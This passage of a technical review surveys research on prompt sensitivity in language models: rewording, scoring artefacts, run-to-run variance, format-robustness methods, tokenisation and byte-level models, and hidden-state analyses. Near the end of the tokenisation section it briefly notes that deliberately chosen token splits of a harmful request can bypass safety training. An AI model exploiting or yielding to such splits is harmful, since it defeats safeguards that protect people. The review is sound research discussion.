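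Rewording matters more directly in medicine, where patients and doctors describe the same symptom in different words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Some prompts replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and others changed the sentence structure. The "response rate" was 98–99% on the original questions, about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with changed structure. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt but chose pulmonary oedema from the restructured one.

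This is weak evidence about clinical accuracy. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses but also counts the wrong diagnosis in this example as a failure, so it is unclear whether the figures measure correct answers or merely usable ones. A fall of five points on 100 questions is five questions, which chance could produce. Some replacements also changed the meaning, as when "auscultation" (listening to a patient's chest) became "stethoscope". The software that selected the replacements measured similarity between sentences, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

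### How much of the spread comes from the scoring

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave more wrong answers. Scoring software for multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of having it write a reply. If a prompt template makes the model likely to begin its reply with "The correct option is", the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token may reveal little about which option it would go on to name. For open questions, the software may look for the answer in a fixed format or count the words that the reply shares with a reference answer, so a correct reply can lose marks for its format or wording.

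Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring produced much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that differed in instruction wording, option labels and the way they asked for an answer. The researchers scored the replies with the usual rigid methods and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

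The two methods gave very different results for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The lowest score more plausibly reflects a scoring failure than a lack of knowledge. It is about what guessing among four options would give, and a model that can answer 90% of the questions is unlikely to lose all its knowledge of science when the template changes.

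Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. The first two columns of figures below give the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates produce the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Both figures in a row cover the same models. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
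|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The row for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, supports the objection. Its rule-based scorer uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, and it measured as little sensitivity as the judge did. So the problem is scorers that reject correct answers, and a good scorer need not be a language model. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini also made little difference on ARC-Challenge. For example, Llama's average accuracy was 82.8% with one judge and 82.6% with the other.

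The results for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, support the objection less. Even with the judge, the ranking of the four open models depended heavily on the template. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, presumably because they beat the open ones under almost any template. Fair scoring stabilised comparisons between models of clearly different ability much more than comparisons between similar ones.

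The 12 templates are also a limited test, because they changed only the text around a question, not the question itself. The objection is therefore strongest against studies of formatting and weaker against studies that reword the question. It may apply to the collapse of GPT-4o's score with question marks as the separator, since an odd separator may have changed the form of the model's replies more than their content.

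### Stable averages, unstable questions

For the human check, annotators marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma 2 on the three multiple-choice sets and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others. For 73% of the 300 questions, the replies were all correct or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on the other questions, about 80 in total, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. This happened with 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions. Rigid scoring cannot explain these differences because people marked the replies.

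Average accuracy can remain stable while many individual answers change, because the changes cancel out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and that on 140 of them each template has an independent, even chance of producing the right answer. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25) ≈ 5.9, so accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The results for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge were similar: correctness depended on the template for 14% of the sampled questions, and the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.5 points. Someone choosing between two models can rely on such an average, but a user who asks one of the 140 questions in the example has only an even chance of getting the right answer.

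On the other hand, 12 templates provide many opportunities for a single disagreement. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, and from it one can work out how often two templates disagree. If κ is the kappa and p the overall share of correct answers, two templates picked at random give different marks on a share of questions equal to

(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

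For GPQA Diamond, κ is 0.67 and the second factor is at most 0.5, so two templates disagree on at most about one question in six. At least one of the 12 templates disagrees with the others on far more questions, 48%, but one in six is still too many for anyone who depends on a single answer.

Gemma 2 was much less stable on GPQA Diamond than on the easier ARC-Challenge. This fits the theoretical prediction that wording matters most on questions near the limit of a model's ability.

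### Variation between runs of the same prompt

Some answers would have changed without any rewording. If a model samples its replies and gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance that it is right in all 12 runs is 0.9¹², or 28%. A researcher who ran each of 12 templates once would usually find at least one wrong answer and might blame the template. Hua and colleagues avoided this by using greedy decoding.

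Greedy decoding, which many programs select by setting the temperature to zero, removes the random draw, but a real server can still give different answers to identical prompts. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00 both times, but adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.01. A server that handles many users' requests together may split up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

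*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) measured separately how much answers vary between phrasings and between runs of the same phrasing. GPT-4.1 wrote questions that call for a numerical estimate in transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions that asked for different things, for instance by changing a person's income, and each version had 10 paraphrases. A model made the paraphrases by translating the question through a chain of languages and back into English. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families answered each prompt 25 times at temperature 1, producing almost 1.8 million answers.

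The variance of the answers splits into three parts. If v is the answer, "intent" is what the question asks for and "prompt" is the exact wording, then

Var(v) = Var(E[v | intent]) + E[Var(E[v | prompt] | intent)] + E[Var(v | prompt)]

The first part is the variation between questions that ask for different things, the second is the variation between paraphrases of one question, and the third is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model estimates how long two trips will take, with each question phrased in two ways. Its average answers are 9 and 11 minutes for the short trip and 19 and 21 for the long one, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4. The three parts are then 25, 1 and 4, or 83%, 3% and 13% of the total. If the variance between repeated answers were 100 instead, the shares would be 20%, 1% and 79%, even though rewording would still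 change the average answer by 2 minutes.

Models of different sizes showed a similar contrast. The content of the question explained about 20% of the variance in answers from the two small Llama models, and about 50% for the larger Llama and the two Gemma models. The small models' answers varied mostly at random. But the larger models reacted more to paraphrasing, and wording accounted for a larger share of the variation that the prompt could explain. Lower temperatures reduced the random variation, especially in the small models, but did not remove this trade-off. Size alone did not determine the results, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

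The translations may have changed the meaning slightly, and any such change would be counted as an effect of wording. Human checkers found that the paraphrases largely preserved the meaning. All five models also received the same paraphrases, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact shares.

Kunievsky and Evans define "intent" narrowly, as what the user wants the model to say, so their results don't show whether models detect hidden malicious purposes. The stranded driver and the thief both want instructions for opening a locked car, so under this definition they have the same intent, and a model that helps them equally does nothing wrong. Testing whether a model distinguishes them requires pairs of prompts that differ in purpose.

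### How consistent the newest models are

The models in these studies are one to several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests current models and separates repeated runs from changes to the prompt. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change layout details while requiring the same skill.

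Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The strictest score estimates the probability that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, 16 correct answers in total. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on prompt j, the score for a family is the product over its four prompts of

C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of n. A single mistake is expensive. If a model makes one error in its 24 answers, the affected prompt contributes C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, and the score for the whole family falls to one third.

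| Model | Correct on one run | Correct on four runs of one prompt | Correct on all 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

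The first five models, which are the best by the strictest score, answer 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single run but average 85.8% on whole families. Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers out of 16. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would manage that only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts.

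GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates this clustering. It scores almost the same on four runs of a prompt as on one, so it fails certain prompts nearly every time and hardly ever fails the others. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes failed.

These failures seldom reflect a missing skill. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one prompt that the model failed, and it solved the other three on all six runs. But wording may not be the cause, because a variant can have a different answer from the original and can be harder. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. If phrasing affected each model differently,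 the failures would be more scattered. The drop between single runs and families is therefore better evidence of general unreliability than of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the error rates are higher than on ordinary easy questions. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, and misperceived images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the strictest measure. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the originals correctly, but they did not attempt the variants or repeat the test, so their score on 16 answers in a row is unknown.

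Rigid scoring explains little of these results. One model graded the answers, and a second model reviewed those marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been acceptable. In 8% of the wrong answers, the tested model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and so missed the detail that had been changed. As with the altered logic puzzles described earlier, the model reacted too little to the prompt's wording.

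Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on families about mathematics and following procedures from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual families only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Attempts to reduce the sensitivity

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for making models less sensitive to prompt format. It tested them on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in 10 formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

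The most successful method, Batch Calibration, corrects for a format's tendency to favour one answer. It averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts this average from the answer's log-probability on each question, which is equivalent to dividing the answer's probability by its typical value. Suppose a format typically gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, but on one question gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Division gives 0.75 for "yes" and 2 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no". The method reduced the spread significantly in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all of them.

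Batch Calibration assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. If "yes" is the right answer to most questions, the correction removes a justified preference for "yes". When the researchers altered the tasks so that 90% of the examples had the same answer, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

Averaging a model's probabilities over several formats reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average. Another method, which penalised answers that changed when random tokens in the prompt changed, ranked last in overall performance. Further training on examples in varied formats greatly improved accuracy, but it reduced the spread in only one model, made no significant difference in six and increased it in one. The fifth method added a penalty for giving different answers to the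 same question in two formats. Ordinary training doesn't compare wordings directly like this, but the method produced a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found similar limits. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on new tasks with larger changes of wording. Training on several phrasings usually helped. With its worst template, the smallest Llama model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But after every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance. A penalty for inconsistent answers and a method that pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together mostly did no better than using one template per training batch. Both had their intended effect during training, but that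 effect did not carry over to new tasks. The main score counts overlapping words, so some of the remaining gap may be due to rigid scoring.

How the answer was obtained also had a large effect. Seleznyov and colleagues found that scores varied more between formats when models wrote a reply that had to match exactly than when the option with the highest probability was taken as the answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 0.16 with written replies and 0.015 with probabilities. This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, who found that probability scoring made the same model look highly unstable. The solved examples may explain the difference, since they showed the model what form the answer should take in each format. Exact matching is as rigid as the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise, and can also reject a correct reply.

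Stronger models were steadier to begin with. On 10 of the tasks, the spread averaged 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, although it still reached 8–10 points for these two on some tasks. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* found the same pattern across 132,000 prompt variants, where higher average performance went with lower variance. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that averages 97% accuracy can score at most 3 points above its average on any prompt and can score far below it on only a few.

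Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them or see all their probabilities, so Seleznyov and colleagues also tried voting. The model answers the same question posed in several formats, and the most common answer is used. Voting cut the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 without lowering accuracy, and it helped in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. However, each question must be run once per format.

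## Experiments that change only how text is split into tokens

Because a typo changes the text and the tokens at once, the cleanest way to test the tokens alone is to keep every character and change only the split. A vocabulary contains short tokens as well as long ones, which means that many token sequences spell the same text. The tokeniser always produces the same one, the canonical tokenisation, but researchers who run a model themselves can feed it another. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, use the example of "probable", which a network could receive in any of these forms:

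| Split | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Canonical | probable |
| Two pieces | prob, able |
| Single characters | p, r, o, b, a, b, l, e |

An eight-letter word has seven gaps between its letters, and each may or may not be a token boundary, so the word has up to 2⁷ = 128 splits. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a model answered equally well with every split, the position of the boundaries could not be the cause of its brittleness. But if it worked only with the canonical split, any typo that broke a word into unfamiliar pieces could make that word unreadable to the model.

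Lower accuracy on other splits is hard to interpret, however. Models see almost only canonical splits in training, so the drop may partly reflect unfamiliarity with any other split. Chat users also never send non-canonical splits. The test therefore measures how much a model depends on its usual tokens, but not how many everyday errors those tokens cause.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

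Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They split the prompts either at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. On average, the models kept these shares of their normal scores:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

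Qwen loses surprisingly little accuracy on input unlike anything in its training, but the other two models lose much more. On MMLU, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy from 71.7% to 64.4% and OLMo's from 59.5% to 30.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

An unusual split can even help when a task depends on letters or digits. When text was split into single characters, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Llama's tokeniser normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, giving 1, 000 and 000, so that the last group always held the hundreds, tens and ones. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers then rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model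 and the text were the same in both conditions, so the canonical split caused many of the arithmetic errors.

Models seem to handle text split into single characters by reassembling the words internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states at each layer with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens were among the closest matches, depending on the model and the benchmark. They then removed the component of the hidden states that pointed towards each rebuilt word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began in the late ones, so the model relies on the rebuilt words early on.

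The number of words a model rebuilds does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On easy science questions, Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt 70% of the tokens and lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 7B rebuilt 54% and lost 2.3 points. When a model rebuilds the words may matter more, since Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers.

### Why base models fail where tuned models cope

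Base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, wrote near-gibberish when prompts were split into single-character tokens. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one model's reply contained misspellings such as "glade tio hear" and "gauests". The reply was still on topic, which suggests that the model had understood the question.

Zheng and colleagues checked this with two tests on the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model had to repeat an oddly split word, and the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. In the second, it had to choose which of two words was misspelled, given a real misspelling in its canonical split and a correctly spelled word in an odd split. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, both close to chance. Both versions recognise the word but cannot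 tell an odd split from a misspelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it follows oddly split text with misspellings of its own, whereas a tuned model has learned to reply fluently even to a badly written request.

In a further experiment, the researchers tuned a small base model in several ways and measured what share of the words it wrote were common English words. The share was 79% with ordinary instruction tuning, but 7% without the markers that separate the request from the answer. It was 18% when the markers were kept but the requests and answers were replaced with the two halves of ordinary passages. The model apparently has to learn that the answer is a separate turn, which need not share the style of the request. This fits the theory that a model treats its prompt as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing, and that a base model therefore takes an odd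 split into tokens as a sign of a careless writer.

The split still affects the answers of tuned models. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B programming problems in many different splits and used greedy decoding, so that only the split could change the answer. Some splits let the model solve problems it had failed with the canonical split, but on easier problems a new split often made performance worse. During training, performance on unusual splits improved along with performance on the canonical one, most sharply at instruction tuning.

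The researchers also tested typos in place of unusual splits. For the same number of attempts, the model solved more problems when prompts had typos than when they had unusual splits. The researchers infer that typos affect the model in other ways besides changing how text is split. But the unusual splits also caused more failures per attempt and may have been a stronger disturbance, so the comparison cannot establish how much of a typo's effect comes from the change in tokens.

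### Languages other than English

English is a favourable case because much of the text that developers use to build vocabularies is in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 23.8% relative to normal, about twice the drop that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model on their benchmarks. Qwen3 8B's score fell by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the drops were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

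The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Unusual splits also make the input longer, which could itself cause losses. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only splits within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries must matter.

They present further training on varied splits as a remedy. After training on English science questions, each split in 30 different ways, Qwen's accuracy across all the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits. The relative loss barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the model improved at the task but depended on the usual tokens about as much as before. Training on 30 copies of the canonical split produced most of the accuracy gain.

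### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

Forcing unusual splits on a trained model cannot show how it would have turned out if it had been trained with a different tokeniser. For *TokSuite*, researchers trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokeniser. The models were otherwise identical in design and were trained on the same sources for the same number of steps. A token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in each of those models.

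Native speakers then altered 40 easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, adding mistakes and variations that people really produce. Smaller sets covered arithmetic and science. The score is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The columns below are named after tokenisers, so the GPT-4o column shows results for a small model with GPT-4o's tokeniser. ByT5's tokeniser has no learned vocabulary and splits text into bytes.

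| Change to the question | Average of 14 | ByT5 (bytes) | TokenMonster | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 11% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| Typos, scanning errors and spacing, English | 15% | 14% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| The same, other languages | 21% | 18% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Wrong keyboard or Latin script, other languages | 31% | 30% | 23% | 30% | 33% |
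| Optional accents and vowel marks, other languages | 44% | 44% | 33% | 51% | 55% |
| Decorative Unicode letters, English | 53% | 53% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| Average of all categories | 24% | 22% | 17% | 24% | 26% |

Moving the space in the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") makes Llama's tokeniser produce the fragments "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", while the byte model receives almost the same sequence as before. Even so, the byte model lost nearly as much accuracy as the average model on noisy English, and did clearly better only on spelling and grammar.

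The most robust tokeniser, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text. *TokSuite* suggests that this may be because it limits the number of ways to encode the same word, for example by treating "hello" with and without a leading space alike. However, its model was less accurate on the original questions. Decorative letters were the largest weakness in the table, but XGLM's tokeniser removes most of it by converting them to ordinary letters before splitting the text. Its model's accuracy fell by only 11% on questions with decorative letters.

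The average loss ranged from 17% to 27%, so the choice of tokeniser matters, but every model lost a good deal. *TokSuite* concludes that tokeniser design matters more than model size, because models with the Llama tokeniser and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. That conclusion seems too strong. The largest model lost four points less than the other two, which equals the gap between Llama's tokeniser and plain bytes. The 14 tokenisers also differ in several ways, and none of the models had instruction tuning, which made a large difference in the tests with odd splits.

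### How much of a typo's damage comes from the tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing 10% of the characters in a text changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting 10% of the words. Much of that difference arises because a text has more characters than words, so 10% of the characters amounts to more edits. Each replaced character also changed more tokens, about three, compared with between one and two for each deleted word.

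Most of the tests used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Deleting words had almost the same effect on nine such models, but the effect of replacing characters differed quite a lot between them. Among models with the same tokeniser, the differences were roughly half as large. The tokeniser therefore helps explain why some models tolerate typos better than others.

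Tao and colleagues gave the same further training to one model that takes single characters as input and three that take ordinary tokens. With 10% of characters replaced, the character model kept 70% of its normal score, and the token models kept 53% on average. If the tokeniser were the only difference, it would account for about a third of the token models' loss (17 of 47 points). This figure is rough because the models' earlier training also differed. The remaining loss is unsurprising, since a wrong letter removes information that no way of splitting the text can restore.

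Training can also make language models less sensitive to replaced characters without changing the tokeniser. In one experiment, further training on noisy text reduced the effect of these replacements on next-token probabilities by more than 40%.

### Why letters are hard

The best-known evidence for the tokenisation explanation is that chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The network receives token numbers instead of letters, so to count letters it has to rely on spellings learned from indirect evidence, such as texts that spell words out or related words that split differently.

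Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models on questions of this kind. The strongest was GPT-4o, now an old model:

| Task | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find the first position of a letter | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find the last position of a letter | 63.1% | 32.4% |

Accuracy in counting a given letter had almost no relation to the number of tokens in the word (an average correlation of −0.05), although one might expect more errors on words that form one long token if tokens hide letters. Accuracy was more strongly related to the length of the word (−0.21) and the correct count (−0.31), as it would be for a model that is simply bad at counting. When the task was to find the first position of a letter, accuracy fell as the token containing that letter got longer (−0.23),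 which suggests that long tokens do obscure where a letter is.

These correlations cannot rule out the tokeniser as a cause of counting errors, because all seven models use tokens that hide letters to some degree. In a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues gave Llama every letter separately. Its error rate at counting fell from 33.5% to 26.5%, so about four fifths of the errors remained. Some of those may be due to the unfamiliar input, but access to individual letters is clearly not enough for accurate counting.

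Newer models that reason before answering can work around the problem by writing out a word letter by letter, which makes each letter a separate token. OpenAI's o1, for example, rarely failed the second-letter task that GPT-4 had failed. The tokeniser still makes such tasks more laborious, but not impossible.

### Models without a tokeniser

A byte-level model takes bytes of text as input. Most recent designs group the bytes into longer units inside the network because processing each one separately is slow. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted an existing token-based model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte-level one with less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. They included exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words in the training, then tested the model on CUTE, a benchmark of similar tasks with different words.

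Olmo 3 scored 56.9% on CUTE, and its byte-level version scored 78.6%. Extra training accounts for 16.0 of the 21.7 points gained, since Olmo 3 scored 72.9% when it received the same training but kept its tokeniser. The switch to bytes accounts for the other 5.7. Three earlier byte-level models scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, below the original Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that knowledge of letters comes mainly with scale, and that byte-level models acquire it sooner. Their byte-level Olmo 3 keeps the old token embeddings as an additional input, so it is not a pure test of bytes.

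Tests on noisy text show more precisely what models gain from reading bytes instead of tokens. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) compared H-Net, a byte-level model, with a token-based model that had the same training data and computation. Neither model had been trained on artificially noisy text. Both were tested on noisy versions of HellaSwag, a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%.

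| Change to the text | Token-based | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| Repeated letters | 28.5% | 31.2% |
| Missing letters | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| Letters spaced apart | 31.6% | 30.9% |

Nearly all the benefit is in handling capital letters. A byte-level model has to learn only 26 pairs of small and capital letters, whereas a token-based model has to connect thousands of separate vocabulary entries. When letters were missing or repeated, both models scored close to chance. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), which describes a newer byte-level design, reports an average of 29.0% on clean and altered HellaSwag, against 27.7% for a standard transformer. Guessing would score about 25%, so these results are little evidence about robustness.

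In programming tasks, *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) found that changes to spaces and indentation badly hurt a token-based model but barely affected a 7-billion-parameter byte-level model. Across all kinds of prompt changes, however, the byte-level model's success rate fell from 26.2% to 18.7%. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models remain harder to train efficiently. The leading models at the time of the Bolmo study all used tokens.

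### Where the tokenisation explanation stops

Tokenization, the popular explanation, is well supported for the effects of capitals, spacing and the grouping of digits. It accounts for some of the trouble with letters and some of the damage from typos. It is a much weaker explanation for prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, where the wording changes but every word is spelled correctly, because "Who wrote this book?" and "Who is the author of this book?" are different inputs whether a model receives them as tokens, characters or bytes. Separators between solved examples, such as "@" and "?", also differ at the byte level.

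*Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to the surface form of a prompt hurt models most, while paraphrases did comparatively little harm and sometimes helped. Altering individual words hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as open models, so the weakness was not limited to small models. Some of that loss may come from tokenisation, but an altered word can also be harder to understand.

Tokenisation explains even less about missed intent. If someone asks how to open a car at night without waking the owner, the words that suggest theft are common ones, and models can recognise such words even when they are split into single characters. The one exception, which Ghosh and Jyothi cite from earlier work, is that deliberately chosen splits of a harmful request can get past a model's safety training although the text stays the same. A model's ability to understand text seems to carry over to unfamiliar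 splits more reliably than its tendency to refuse. However, exploiting this requires direct control of the tokens, which a person typing into a chat window does not have.

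## Measurements inside the network when the wording changes

Scoring a model's answers to reworded prompts measures how often its output changes, but not what happens inside it. Researchers who have the model's weights can record its hidden states for two wordings and compare them. They can also steer the model, which means changing its hidden states while it runs, and observe the effect on the output. Recordings can only show that an internal difference accompanies a different answer, so researchers use steering to test whether the difference contributes to it.

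### A limit on how much the answer can change

From any point in the network, the remaining layers act as a function that turns hidden states into a probability for each next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how much the result can change when a rewording changes the hidden state. Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and π the probability of the right answer. For a small difference, calculus gives the approximation

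Δ log π ≈ ∇ log π · Δh

The gradient, ∇ log π, is a list with one entry for each number in the hidden state. Each entry is the rate at which log π changes as that number changes. The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum cannot exceed the product of the two lists' lengths, so

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖

The left side is the size of the change in the answer's log-probability. A change of 0.7 roughly doubles or halves the probability. The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer depends on the hidden state at that layer, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If the product is close to zero, the rewording can hardly affect the answer.

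Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance and the gradient, in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank through the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose, as it did in all 11 models.

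For comparison, Liu and Chu trained an image classifier, ResNet-101. Its representations of pictures from the same class moved closer together through most of the network and apart again only in the last stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models, by contrast, do not group prompts with the same meaning. The models therefore have to learn each wording separately and may not learn them all equally well.

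### Why a high limit proves little

The change in log π depends on the direction of the difference as well as its size, so a high limit does not guarantee a large change. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A difference of (3, 4) has length 5 and changes log π by 2.5, which is the limit. A difference of (4, −3) has the same length but leaves log π unchanged. In 3,000 dimensions, a difference in a random direction changes log π by about 1.5% of the limit on average.

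One of Liu and Chu's own results illustrates this. They repeated the calculation for a digit from 0 to 9 instead of the right answer. The limit was higher for digits than for the answer letters, but the log-probability actually changed much less.

The growth of the limit through the layers is also weak evidence. All layers lead to the same output, so the change in log π is the same whichever layer the formula uses. A valid limit at an early layer would therefore cap that change, regardless of how much the limit grew in later layers. If the actual change exceeds the early limit, the formula has left something out, such as the terms that a first-order approximation drops, which are negligible only when the difference is small.

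Distances are also hard to interpret because they depend on how long the hidden states are. Two hidden states at an angle of about 41 degrees are 0.7 apart if both have length 1, and 70 apart if both have length 100. Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but did not scale the language models' hidden states. The distances in the language models may therefore grow partly because the hidden states get longer from layer to layer.

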